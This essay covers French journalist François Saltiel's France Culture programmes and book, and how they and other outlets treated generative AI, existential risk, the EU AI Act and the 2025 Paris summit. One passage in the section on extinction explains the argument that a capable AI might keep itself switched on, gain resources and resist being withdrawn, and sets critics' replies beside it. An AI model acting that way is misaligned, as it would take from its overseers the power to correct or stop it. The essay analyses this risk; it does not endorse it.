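# François Saltiel and France Culture's "Le Meilleur des mondes" on AI risk and regulation

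## François Saltiel, his programmes and his book on digital life

François Saltiel is a French journalist and author who writes and broadcasts about the effects of digital technology on society. In September 2021 he began presenting "Le Meilleur des mondes", an hour-long weekly discussion programme on France Culture, the French public radio station for ideas and the arts. OpenAI released ChatGPT a little over a year later. While the programme was on air, artificial intelligence (AI) became a political subject as well as a technical one, as some researchers warned that machines might escape human control and the European Union negotiated a law on AI, the AI Act. Saltiel was already critical of the large American technology companies when the programme began, having published a book against them a year earlier.

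France Culture's press kit for the 2021–22 season introduced Saltiel as a journalist on "28 minutes", a current-affairs programme on the Franco-German television channel Arte. He was also a producer and taught at the IFP, the institute of journalism and media studies at Panthéon-Assas University in Paris. His books approach technology through stories about the people who use it.

Flammarion published the first book in 2018. The listener vmagnin gives its full title in *Un podcast hebdomadaire sur notre dystopie quotidienne* (2023), a post on the French free-software site LinuxFr. The title translates as "The tea seller who changed the world with a hashtag, and other stories of # that transform our lives". A hashtag is a word marked with the # sign, which groups posts on one subject. The title, at least, presents a person with no particular power using a new tool to do something large, but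 the mood had changed two years later.

### The contactless society

Saltiel's *La société du sans contact*, again published by Flammarion, came out on 30 September 2020 and runs to 224 pages. "Sans contact" is the French term for paying by tapping a card, and the title applies the name of this small convenience to a whole society. The subtitle means "selfie of a falling world". Flammarion's summary of the argument for booksellers is lurid in places, using words such as "terrifying", but this is the publisher's language and may not reflect Saltiel's own prose.

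The book starts from the claim that people can now live their whole lives behind a screen. They work remotely, algorithms filter their potential partners, and they disguise their private selves on social networks. Paradoxically, these permanently connected people drift apart. Flammarion, the publisher, blames the "architects of Silicon Valley" and says they share values that include transhumanism and libertarianism. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including death. Libertarianism puts individual liberty first and wants as little state as possible, which the publisher says undermines democracy by weakening state sovereignty. The book urges readers to resist the lure of GAFAM, the French shorthand for Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft.

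Several stories carry the argument. Uber dismissed 3,500 employees in a few minutes over the video-call service Zoom. Twitter was considering an offer of remote work for life, and Google, according to Flammarion, was trying to privatise megacities. Lonely people fall for talking machines, and mourners converse with an avatar of the person they have lost. (Of the companies in these stories only Google belongs to GAFAM, which suggests that the word stands here for Silicon Valley in general.)

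The Uber case is the most vivid of these stories, but perhaps the least helpful for judging whether technology isolates people or is only present when they are isolated. Managers decided on the dismissals in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand for the company's rides and closed its offices. Zoom allowed them to dismiss people quickly and without meeting them in person. That is an ugly way to lose a job, and it is literally "contactless", but it is little evidence of whether the people on the call became lonelier afterwards. Remote work could make people more or less isolated, since someone who stops commuting sees less of colleagues and possibly more of family and neighbours.

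The two stories about machines support the thesis less well, because in both of them the isolation comes first. Flammarion describes the people who become attached to talking machines as "esseulés", left alone. The mourners have lost someone to death, a loss that no Californian company caused. A machine might then make matters worse, if an hour with it replaces an hour with a friend, or it might comfort a person who had no friend to call. To find out which, a researcher would have to follow lonely people over time and compare those who took up such a machine with similar people who did not. An anecdote cannot show this, and stories chosen for their strangeness, as these seem to be since Flammarion advertises them as "insolites", unusual, are especially poor evidence about how most people live.

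The publication date makes the difficulty worse. In September 2020, France was six months past the start of its first lockdown. People were behind screens and cut off from each other, but the virus and the rules against it had isolated them, and for many, screens were the only contact left. Screen use and isolation went together so closely that year that it was especially unclear whether one had caused the other.

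A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. Technology can do harm without creating loneliness if companies make money from people who are already lonely. A firm that sells company to lonely people has no commercial reason to make them less lonely. Similarly, once dismissal by video call is normal, managers are spared the embarrassment of firing people in person. On this reading, the stories are early examples of practices that could spread, and a reader can take them seriously without believing that screens made society fall apart. Flammarion's summary makes the stronger, causal claim that people are drifting apart "under the sway" of permanent connection, and offers only the stories as evidence.

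The charge about ideas raises a separate problem, because transhumanism and libertarianism do not entail each other. Someone might want the state to pay for research into longer life, and plenty of people who dislike the state do not want to live for ever. Flammarion names no executive who holds either view. Companies also have a financial motive to avoid tax or regulation, so a conflict between Google and a city government would look much the same whatever anyone at Google believed. The ideas might explain ambitions that profit does not, such as spending on projects to defeat ageing. The complaint about sovereignty is stronger because it does not depend on these ideas. If a private company runs services that a city used to run, voters lose some control over them.

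This complaint and the remedy are also somewhat in tension. If the problem is that companies are weakening states, the obvious answer is for states to make and enforce laws. The publisher instead promises a call to resist the "sirens". Sirens work by temptation, so this puts much of the burden on the user.

The book already covered AI two years before ChatGPT. Its talking machines and avatars of the dead are conversational AI, and the algorithms that filter love are a simpler related technology, software that ranks possible partners. In each case the machine stands in for a human being or comes between two of them. In Flammarion's account, the people to fear are the machines' owners, and no system escapes its makers' control. Such an escape is the core of what AI researchers call existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over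 the future.

The book's hostility to transhumanism is somewhat relevant to that too. Several early writers on existential risk from AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, were prominent transhumanists. A reader convinced by this part of the book would have grounds to distrust their warnings before looking at the arguments. That would be weak reasoning, since a transhumanist can be right about a danger, but it is a fairly common reaction to Silicon Valley's talk of catastrophe.

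### The Friday evening hour

A year after the book, France Culture gave Saltiel a programme on Fridays from 9 to 10 p.m. It took its name from the French title of Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, in which the state breeds people for their rank and keeps them content with a drug. The irony is sharper in French than in English because "Le meilleur des mondes" means "the best of worlds", which echoes the philosopher Leibniz's claim that ours is the best of all possible worlds, a claim Voltaire ridiculed in *Candide*.

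France Culture built its announcement on this double meaning. The station wrote that the border is thin between fiction and reality, between utopia and dystopia, and between the promise of a better world and Huxley's version of one, and that the programme would explore it every week with three guests. This let Saltiel use a novel or a film to introduce a real product, or ask which story a real product resembled. The method is useful for technologies that do not fully exist yet, because there are few facts to report about them. But framing technologies as utopian or dystopian leaves no natural place for one that turns out to be mildly useful, or for the question of whether it works.

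The station's stated aim was to debate the future and to question the new technologies "qui reconfigurent notre société" (which reconfigure our society). These two goals are slightly at odds, because debating the future supposes that people can still choose it, while the quoted phrase describes society as something technology changes. The same assumption caused problems in the book. This is a small instance of framing, the choice of question, vocabulary and guests that makes some sides of a subject prominent and leaves others out. In the same press kit, Sandrine Treiner, then the station's director, described the new programme much more plainly, as a magazine about the uses of digital technology.

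Saltiel was the programme's "producteur", which in French public radio means the person who conceives a programme and usually presents it. He therefore had a say in the subject, the guests and the questions, and those choices are fair evidence of what he thought worth discussing. They are weaker evidence of what he believed, because an interviewer often voices a fear so that a guest can answer it, and will put the opposite case to the next guest for the same reason. With three guests in an hour, most of the opinions on air were bound to be other people's. Those guests might also agree with one another, whether they were critics of Silicon Valley or its engineers.

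Guests could come from well outside the technology industry. In *Philosophy and contemporary technology* (2022), the philosopher Pierre Cassou-Noguès lists an interview with Saltiel for the programme on Friday 17 June 2022, at the end of the first season. The station also scheduled the programme alongside others on social subjects. In the third season, 2023–24, the other weekday magazines at 9 p.m. covered education, the environment, justice and geography, while the station's science programmes aired in the afternoon.

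vmagnin, a regular listener who found the programme more dystopian than utopian, recommended it to LinuxFr readers in January 2023, midway through its second season, under a headline about "our daily dystopia". According to the post, every episode was then still available to stream on the station's site, but listeners could download only those from the previous two months.

### The morning column, and after

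In autumn 2023 Saltiel gained a second slot on the station with "Un monde connecté" ("A connected world"), a new daily column in Guillaume Erner's breakfast programme, "Les Matins". France Culture (2023) announced that he would analyse one news story about digital technology each day at 8.52. The next item in the schedule started at 8.55, so he had three minutes at most.

The three-minute column is better evidence of Saltiel's own opinions than the hour-long programme, because he speaks alone and any judgement in it is his. But a column that short has room for a piece of news and a remark about it, and seldom for an objection and a reply. Its topics also follow the news, so a run of columns on AI may reflect a busy month for AI companies more than a preoccupation of Saltiel's. The station promised analysis of the news rather than a personal manifesto, so a column reporting a researcher's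 alarm does not by itself show that Saltiel is alarmed.

Aurélie Jean, a scientist and co-founder of a technology start-up, also had a weekly slot on "Les Matins" that season, at 7.56, on algorithms and the digital world. "Le Meilleur des mondes" still ran for an hour on Fridays, with a repeat on Saturdays at 10 p.m. Saltiel had an hour of discussion and up to fifteen minutes of solo commentary a week, more airtime for technology than he has had in any season since.

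The weekly hour of "Le Meilleur des mondes" did not return in autumn 2024. France Culture (2024) moved its weekday social magazines from 9 p.m. to 8 p.m. and gave the 9 p.m. hour to fiction, poetry and readings. It kept the programmes on education, the environment and justice but dropped those on geography and technology. The Friday magazine became "Douce France", Nora Hamadi's programme about life in the country. "Le Meilleur des mondes" no longer appears in the schedule in the station's press kit, which gives no explanation. "Un monde connecté" stayed at 8.52, but no longer had Jean's slot beside it.

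"Le Meilleur des mondes" ran for three seasons, from September 2021 to the summer of 2024, a period that included the arrival of ChatGPT and most of the making of the AI Act. It ended before the AI Action Summit, the international meeting in Paris in February 2025, by which time Saltiel's regular slot was the morning column. A special broadcast could still have been added after the schedule was printed in August, but anything he said on air about the summit is more likely to have been short and solo than part of an hour's debate.

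In the 2025–26 season Saltiel again had a weekly hour-long programme, this time about the news. "La Fabrique de l'information" ("The making of news") aired on Fridays from 2 to 3 p.m. France Culture said it would examine how news is produced, from newsrooms to online content creators, and how disinformation works. Such a programme can cover AI as a means of writing or faking news, which is a narrower subject than technology's effects on society. His column now ran only from Monday to Thursday, because Gilles Gressani of the journal *Le Grand Continent* took over the Friday slot with a piece on international affairs. Saltiel also covered digital technology in "Le Fil Culture G", a series of short audio and video pieces for the Radio France app, in which other contributors covered subjects such as cookery, history and philosophy.

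The station described the three broadcasts as covering "new technologies" in 2021, "digital" news in 2023 and "disinformation" in 2025, and did not mention AI in any of the announcements. Saltiel's programmes covered AI as one subject among others, and none was devoted to it.

He is still on the breakfast programme in the current season, 2026–27. In September, Radio Actu's *Rentrée 2026 : France Culture renouvelle sa grille* (2026) named him among the regular contributors to the revised "Les Matins", alongside Gressani, the political columnist Jean Leymarie and the culture critic Lucile Commeaux.

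## Generative AI and existential risk on air

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about three months into the second season of "Le Meilleur des mondes", so Saltiel had a weekly hour to discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) almost from the start of public interest in it. Explaining his aims for the programme in an interview with Méta-Media (2025), France Télévisions' media-trends journal, he complained that general news media treat digital technology as an aspect of politics or health rather than as a discipline of its own. He said the word "algorithm" comes up in the media every ten minutes, but few people know what algorithms are or who designs them.

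The programme's best-documented episode on ChatGPT took a philosophical approach, focusing on what such machines do to their users' minds rather than on how their algorithms work or which companies design them.

### From ChatGPT to TikTok

The episode aired in April 2023 as "De ChatGPT à TikTok : repenser l'esprit à l'ère numérique" ("From ChatGPT to TikTok: rethinking the mind in the digital age"). Anne Alombert, who teaches contemporary French philosophy at Université Paris 8, was one of the guests. Her CV, Université Paris 8's *Anne Alombert*, gives the title and month but doesn't list the other guests, so it doesn't show who disagreed with her or about what.

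The title frames the discussion by pairing ChatGPT with TikTok, which assumes that both affect the mind, apparently so much that the mind needs rethinking. The two work differently, since ChatGPT writes a text when a user asks for one, while TikTok picks the next video unprompted. They also raised different worries. People worried about TikTok because it was hard to put down, whereas in the spring of 2023 they worried about ChatGPT for other reasons, such as pupils handing in its essays or the program making things up. A listener who thought of ChatGPT as a handy way to write routine emails would have had to reject the question's premise.

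The question suited Alombert, who worked from 2016 to 2020 on a research programme directed by the philosopher Bernard Stiegler. He thought of every technology as a *pharmakon*, Greek for both remedy and poison. The standard example is writing. Notes preserve what memory would lose, but people who rely on them exercise their memory less. Alombert still starts from this example. In La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a conversation with Henri Verdier, a former French ambassador for digital affairs, she says that philosophy began with the question of what technology does to our minds, as alphabetic writing was spreading.

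Applied to ChatGPT, the argument would run roughly as follows. Writing let people store memory outside their heads, but they still had to find the words. A text generator supplies the words too. Many people discover what they think by working out a sentence, so if they hand that work over, they may lose practice at thinking as well as at writing. Alombert used the phrase "automation of thought" in the title of an article that July. The harm she has in mind would begin with ordinary use and would not require an intelligent machine.

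I think the comparison with writing is also where the argument is most exposed, because writing turned out well.

Plato has Socrates warn that writing will make people forgetful. It probably did weaken the kind of memory that let poets recite epics, but it also made law, history and mathematics possible on a far larger scale. A defender of ChatGPT can argue that its benefits also justify the loss of some skill. Alombert's side can reply that most people gained from writing only once schools taught them to read and write, and that a company which profits from frequent use has little reason to provide similar teaching for AI.

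Alombert came to the studio with a settled view. She published four articles on ChatGPT that same month, including one on "the myth of AI" and the dangers of "computational automata", and another on how to prevent manipulation. One appeared with the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the French government on digital policy and which she had joined in 2021. The discussion would have been very different with a co-guest from an AI company than with two more critics.

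She had been on the programme before, in February 2022, to discuss how to reinvent social networks, a month after the Conseil published her report on the attention economy. She came back in November 2023 for an episode on choice in the digital age. The programme invited the same guest to discuss social networks and ChatGPT, which suggests that it treated generative AI at least partly as a continuation of the history of the platforms. This is partly reasonable, since some of the same companies are involved and want some of the same things from their users. But it makes it easy to miss what is new, above all that these systems can carry out tasks as well as hold people's attention.

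The TikTok comparison could also have led to a discussion of losing control of AI. Researchers who fear this often use recommendation algorithms as an everyday example. A company sets the software to maximise viewing time, and because outrage keeps people watching, the software promotes it even though nobody asked for that.

### Artificial friends

Saltiel expresses his own opinion on AI most clearly when discussing emotional attachment to chatbots. By June 2025 he had devoted an edition of his morning column, "Un monde connecté", to Meta head Mark Zuckerberg's wish to turn chatbots into people's new friends. When Alexandra Klinnik raised the column in an interview for Méta-Media, Saltiel explained the reasoning behind it.

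Saltiel starts well before AI, with voice messages. A conversation is a risk, he says, because the other person may interrupt or say something unexpected. A voice message removes that risk, since the speaker can talk for minutes and the listener has time to prepare a reply. Video calls bring people closer but only simulate eye contact, because each person is looking at a camera lens, a point Saltiel takes from the philosopher Byung-Chul Han. Chatbots go further and simulate language, thought and understanding. They may have a first name and address the user with the familiar "tu", but Saltiel sees no exchange at all. He compares using one to talking to a vacuum cleaner ("On parle à un aspirateur") that gives the impression of intelligence but is just as stupid as any other.

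By his own test, though, a chatbot does better than a voice message, because it answers at once and can say things its user neither expected nor wanted to hear. But it removes the social risk of conversation, since the user can't hurt its feelings or lose its respect and can close the window at any moment. That seems a better reason than its supposed stupidity to doubt that it can be a friend.

The vacuum cleaner comparison also conflates two claims. One is that chatbots do not understand what they write, which philosophers still dispute. The other is that they are not capable of much, which was already wrong in June 2025, when they could write working software. The difference matters for the argument about extinction, because a machine's abilities could make it dangerous even if it understands nothing.

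Saltiel first says that Zuckerberg is trying to make up for a loneliness he "partly" created, and that social networks "partly" isolate us. Flammarion's summary of Saltiel's 2020 book had no such qualification. By the end of the same answer, Saltiel has dropped the "partly" and says Zuckerberg is selling a remedy for an illness he caused himself. Saltiel calls this typical of new technologies, where a company creates the problem, offers the solution and profits from both.

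This charge applies well to Meta, which makes its money from advertising and earns more the longer people stay. It applies less well to a company that charges a monthly fee and pays for computing every time a subscriber writes, though that company also wants to keep its subscribers. Saltiel still draws a general conclusion about corporate power. He says that the GAFA companies will not change, because their business model depends on capturing attention, and that people should stop expecting them to. He prefers building attractive alternatives and improving education to banning things.

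These broadcasts do not cover work, copyright or AI in schools, although a weekly technology programme may well have covered them on other Fridays.

### The argument over extinction

Two public appeals put existential risk in the news during the programme's second season. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

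The case for acting early does not depend on machines being conscious or hostile. Engineers train a model and then test it, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so a company can release a system whose aims it cannot fully check. Whatever those aims are, the system will usually achieve them better if it stays switched on and has more money, computers or access. A company can withdraw today's models when they misbehave, but it might not be able to withdraw one capable enough to resist, and it would then have no opportunity to correct its mistake. Even a fairly small chance of that would justify precautions now, before anyone can be sure the danger is real.

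Critics answer that an executive who warns that a product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful it is, and that strict rules for future superintelligence might keep out smaller competitors while leaving present business alone. Revue Politique et Parlementaire, reviewing a book by the philosopher Daniel Andler, reports that he doubts that "strong" AI, a machine with general intelligence like a person's, is close. On this account, alarm about it often masks more concrete dangers, including threats to jobs, surveillance and the use of technology as a substitute for politics. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) treats the March letter as part of a mythology in which more computing power is about to produce a superhuman mind. It points out that the philosopher Gilbert Simondon was already criticising this way of imagining technology in the 1960s.

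The point about motives has some force, since Elon Musk signed the March letter and launched his own AI company within months. But it does not apply to Hinton, who left Google that May in order to speak freely, and asking companies to stop training their best models would be a strange way to promote them. The long history of a fear also does not show that it is mistaken this time. The complaint about masking is harder to dismiss. A politician may well find it easier to deplore a hypothetical machine than to restrict surveillance software, because the software has buyers and sellers who will object. Still, the March letter raised propaganda and job losses alongside the loss of control, so it did not present these concerns as alternatives.

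Among Saltiel's known guests, Alombert was closest to the critics. On 28 May 2023, two days before the extinction statement, she discussed human and artificial intelligence with Andler on the international station RFI. In June she published an article in the newspaper *L'Humanité* arguing, according to its title, that there is no artificial intelligence and that people should speak of "digital automata" to break with "advertising ideologies". Her scepticism was therefore already public when she returned to Saltiel's programme that November. But she took these positions in print and on another station, and neither her CV nor the episode titles show whether she and Saltiel discussed the letter or the statement on air. No known guest of his made the opposite case.

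Saltiel did not take a side in the Méta-Media interview on whether AI could cause human extinction. His remark about the vacuum cleaner puts him closer to the sceptics about machine intelligence, but he was talking about friendship. Someone can find chatbots stupid company and still worry about where the technology is going.

In February 2025, France Culture devoted an episode to strong AI, titled "From Weak AI to Strong AI: Paranoia", according to SCAI's *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025), a notice from Sorbonne University's AI centre. The guests were the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, the engineer and author Axel Cypel, and Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The notice does not name the programme, but "Le Meilleur des mondes" had already ended and three guests would hardly fit into Saltiel's three-minute column,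 so the episode is evidence of the station's coverage rather than his.

### Who was in the studio

The known guests of "Le Meilleur des mondes" are two philosophers, Alombert with three appearances and Pierre Cassou-Noguès with one. Both are academics, though Alombert also advised the government as a member of the Conseil national du numérique. Cassou-Noguès appeared before ChatGPT's release, and only two of Alombert's appearances came after it. At three guests a week, the programme would have had roughly two hundred guest places between then and the end of its last season. Two appearances are too few to show that Saltiel preferred philosophers to engineers, or that he never invited anyone who considers extinction plausible. The sample includes no company staff, officials, campaigners or artists, though some very probably took part.

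The record is better for "La Fabrique de l'information", Saltiel's later programme on the news. Radio France's *Baromètre du pluralisme* (2026), a monthly list of guests, has thirteen people on its four February broadcasts, eight journalists and five academics. For 2 January, Radio France (2026) lists two more journalists, Natacha Polony and Julien Abhiramia, who returned on 27 February under a slightly different spelling. That makes fourteen people over five broadcasts, none of them from a technology company. (Radio France notes that AI generates the tables and a human checks them.)

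These are the guests one would expect on a programme about journalism. Radio France filed the five broadcasts under crime, health, politics and the media, and none under science and technology. The guests on 20 February, Françoise Daucé, Maxime Audinet and Paul Gogo, all work on Russia, so that broadcast may have dealt with propaganda and perhaps with AI's part in it.

Counting guests by occupation has its own limits. On 4 February 2026 Meredith Whittaker appeared on "Les Matins", the breakfast show that carries Saltiel's column. Radio France correctly counts her as a business figure, since she runs the messaging service Signal, but she is also one of the best-known critics of the large technology companies. The next day Alombert appeared on the station's science programme, "La Science, CQFD", with Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who co-wrote a book on making AI reliably beneficial. Radio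 France filed that broadcast under politics and science.

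## Coverage of the EU AI Act and the 2025 Paris summit

While Saltiel was on France Culture, governments made two large attempts to steer AI: the European Union's AI Act and the AI Action Summit in Paris. No known broadcast of his deals with either, though he may have covered both on the weekly programme or in his morning column. Pod Engine's *Un monde connecté*, a podcast directory page, counts 345 episodes in the column's feed, but the subjects of only a few are known. The feed also includes an April 2026 series on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, by the breakfast presenter, Guillaume Erner. The best evidence of Saltiel's views on regulation is the Méta-Media interview, along with a column about French intelligence.

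### What the law requires

The AI Act sets duties according to the harm a use of AI could do. It bans some uses outright, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and social scoring, which means treating people unfairly because of a score based on their behaviour. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, are legal if the supplier manages the risks, keeps records and makes sure a person can oversee the system. Vallet, who runs the AI department of the CNIL, the French data-protection authority, writes in *How can artificial intelligence be regulated* (2023) that these systems also need compliance testing and the "CE" mark. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the systems underneath products such as ChatGPT. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the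 most powerful models must also test for large-scale dangers and report serious incidents. The code of practice that companies can follow to comply lists loss of control among those dangers.

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models came late. Jacquemelle (2023), in *L'AI Act*, dates the Commission's first proposal to April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. A law that regulates systems by their use is hard to apply to a model that can both write poems and screen job applicants. When Jacquemelle described the draft in October 2023, he listed generative AI as its own category of risk.

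*The EU’s artificial intelligence act, reviewed*, an essay in the European Review of Books, opens with the line "When fear is generalized, the Law responds" and traces that fear to ChatGPT and similar models. The dates only partly support this. The Commission had planned the bans and the high-risk duties before most people had heard of a language model. But the rules on general-purpose models, the part of the Act that France fought, took their final shape after ChatGPT's release.

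### Mistral and the French objection

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules of this kind and proposed codes of conduct instead. The French government feared the rules would hurt Mistral AI, a Paris company that three French researchers had founded that April to compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, owned shares in the company and advised it. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that O had pushed to loosen the EU's rules (linked in an essay in La Grande Conversation, 2024). Negotiators agreed that month to keep binding rules but lighten them for many openly released models, and the European Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024.

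The French objection went beyond one company's lobbying. *La place de l’Europe dans la course à l’IA* (2024), from the Paris think tank Institut Choiseul, points out that European AI runs on technology supplied by American companies. Europe therefore risks regulating from a position of weakness and may hold back its own industry. Compliance is also harder for a start-up than for Google, because a start-up has fewer people to do the paperwork.

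*L'Intelligence artificielle* (2024), from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), is less charitable. It argues that Paris defended innovation because it wanted to secure the growth of a promising firm, and that other states defend their own companies in the same way. That may well be true, but a self-interested objection can still be correct. A better answer is that the heaviest duties are presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold very few had reached in late 2023. La Grande Conversation answers that Europeans who ask where their own Google is forget how much American innovation grew out of massive military investment. If so, lighter rules alone would not produce a European rival.

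On 26 February 2024, less than a month after EU governments endorsed the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested 15 million euros. The sum was small, and a young company needs customers and computing power. But the deal did not help the case for sovereignty, since France had asked for lighter rules partly so that Europe would depend less on American companies.

### Saltiel on regulation and sovereignty

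Saltiel came closest to this argument when he told Méta-Media that he preferred alternatives to bans. He was talking about platforms that rely on attention, and did not apply the point to the AI Act. His view resembles the French government's in 2023, in that both would rather build than forbid. But the government wanted a French champion, while Saltiel wants products that do not depend on capturing people's time.

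Saltiel prefers alternatives to bans, but regulation could help those alternatives compete. A service that lets its users leave when they have finished will tend to lose them to one designed to keep them. A rule limiting how all services keep their users would give the better product a fairer chance, so bans and alternatives are less opposed than he makes them sound. The AI Act does little to help, because it forbids manipulative techniques that cause significant harm but does not restrict the business of selling attention. The law ought to look too weak by Saltiel's standards, though he is not known to have said so.

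Saltiel addresses sovereignty more concretely in his column, *Un monde connecté*. Rephonic's directory page for the column lists an edition on the decision of the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, to renew its contract with the American data-analysis company Palantir for three years. The edition probably dates from late 2025, since a neighbouring one is about a Christmas advertisement. The summary doesn't give Saltiel's opinion of the renewal, but his choice of the story is telling. His 2020 book, according to its publisher, accused technology companies of weakening states, and in this case the state willingly chose to keep working with one.

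The AI Act could not have prevented this, because it exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security. A stricter law would not have solved the problem either, because an intelligence service that wants to leave Palantir needs another supplier whose software works as well. This is the dependence Institut Choiseul had in mind. The column therefore touches on the strongest part of the French government's sovereignty argument.

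The other columns on the page cover Waymo's driverless cars, which have begun to drive more assertively in San Francisco; a supermarket's viral animated advertisement, made without AI; and a magazine issue on the work of murdered or silenced journalists. In these few examples, Saltiel starts from a product, a contract or a publication.

### The Paris summit

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that Britain began in November 2023 with a meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Safety became one of five themes in Paris, alongside AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, promised a tone "neither catastrophising, nor naive", as Fortune (2025) reported. This balanced-sounding phrase implies that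 fear of a catastrophe is an error of temperament, when the question is whether the fear is correct.

French official bodies described the summit's aims differently to different audiences. France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* (2025), from the foreign ministry, described opportunities in health, education and work, along with major challenges. Business France's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), from the agency that seeks foreign investors, gave the main aim as "to promote innovation and stimulate growth". The investment figures fit the second description better. Coffey's *AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures*, a report for the international station RFI, covers Macron's plan for 109 billion euros of investment in AI. Fortune reports that foreign companies pledged a total of 15 billion at France's annual investment conference in 2024. Much of the 109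 billion was also to come from abroad, including from the United Arab Emirates and a Canadian fund, which makes it a questionable basis for independence.

Macron closed the first day of the Paris summit with a speech to ministers, entrepreneurs and investors (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). He promised simpler rules and said Europe had to get back in step with the rest of the world. The AI Act's bans had begun to apply eight days earlier.

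France gave much of a rare gathering of leaders to investment, the work that least required it. Countries rarely need a summit to persuade them to invest, but they do need one to agree on restraint, because a government that slows its own companies while others carry on falls behind and may not make anyone safer. There is still a fair case for the change of emphasis, since jobs and energy are serious subjects and a meeting about extinction alone would have had little to offer a country mainly worried about having no AI industry at all.

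Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the summit's final text, mentions participants from more than 100 countries. About sixty countries signed it, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American objection was nearly the opposite. Vice-President JD Vance, on his first foreign trip in office, welcomed Macron's emphasis on opportunity, according to University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), and warned in the same speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The declaration was not binding, so the refusals had little practical effect, but they showed that the United States, home to the leading laboratories, no longer supported even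 vague language on "inclusive" AI.

Saltiel had his column on both mornings of the summit, just after a news bulletin, but what he covered in it is unknown. That season, Quentin Lafay also hosted a daily evening debate on France Culture, "Questions du soir", which was better suited to a long discussion of the summit. The station broadcast a programme on strong AI six days before the summit opened. Its description, which SCAI reproduces, mentions the coming summit and includes the question of whether people share a definition of an AI that could surpass humans. That question was more prominent in the broadcast than in the summit's official programme.

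### The sister station's special day

France Inter, Radio France's general-interest station, gave most of 10 February to AI. None of it was Saltiel's work, but it shows how another station presented the summit. *IA : il faut qu’on s’parle !* (2025), France Inter's press release for the day, describes a Europe that wants to become a "responsible" technological leader against American and Chinese rivals, and a summit meant to promote ethical AI in the general interest. This is close to the organisers' own account, and it does not mention that being responsible might sometimes mean not leading.

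Five of the sixteen outside guests ran or had founded companies, and they had the most prominent interviews. Patrice Caine, head of the defence group Thales, came on at 7.50. The morning's main interview, at 8.20, was with Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Xavier Niel, the founder of the telecoms group Iliad and an early investor in Mistral. Only the two presenters were there to respond if either complained about European rules.

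At other times that day, five guests discussed medicine, and three more discussed AI's environmental impact, among them Lou Welgryn of the volunteer group Data for Good. The evening programme included a report on the low-paid workers in Kenya who help to train AI. The evening phone-in was the most likely to include an exchange on regulation, because it brought together Florian Douetteau, head of the software company Dataiku, and Murielle Popa-Fabre, a specialist in AI governance at the Council of Europe.

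Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the long interview that evening, live from the Grand Palais. He sells AI and also warns that it could be catastrophic. The next day he called the summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency about security risks. A listener could therefore have heard sharper criticism of the summit from a company head than from the doctors.

Saltiel's known guests on generative AI came from philosophy. Executives would have added practical details those conversations probably lacked, such as what a compliance test costs or what a laboratory does when a model fails one. Executives are most useful when they appear opposite an independent expert, and Saltiel's old weekly hour would have suited this well.

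### The law since the summer of 2026

From 2 August 2026, the Commission could evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act and restrict their access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

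The result is nearly the reverse of what France wanted in 2023. The rules on general-purpose models now have an enforcer, while those on hiring software and credit scoring have been delayed. Companies had some reason to ask for more time. In a consultation that radio.fr's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* described in May 2025, respondents wanted clearer definitions of words such as "autonomy" because they feared the law would cover ordinary software. But an applicant rejected by a faulty program in 2027 will have fewer protections than under the original timetable.

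Saltiel has made no known comment on either change. "La Fabrique de l'information" has probably inherited the podcast feed of "Le Meilleur des mondes". Pod Engine's *Le Meilleur des mondes* lists new weekly episodes under his name up to 30 October 2026, but its description is about media narratives, the subject that France Culture (2025) gave to "La Fabrique de l'information". The three latest episodes are about who sets musical taste, a documentary that troubles Israel, and digital disinformation in Brazil's elections.
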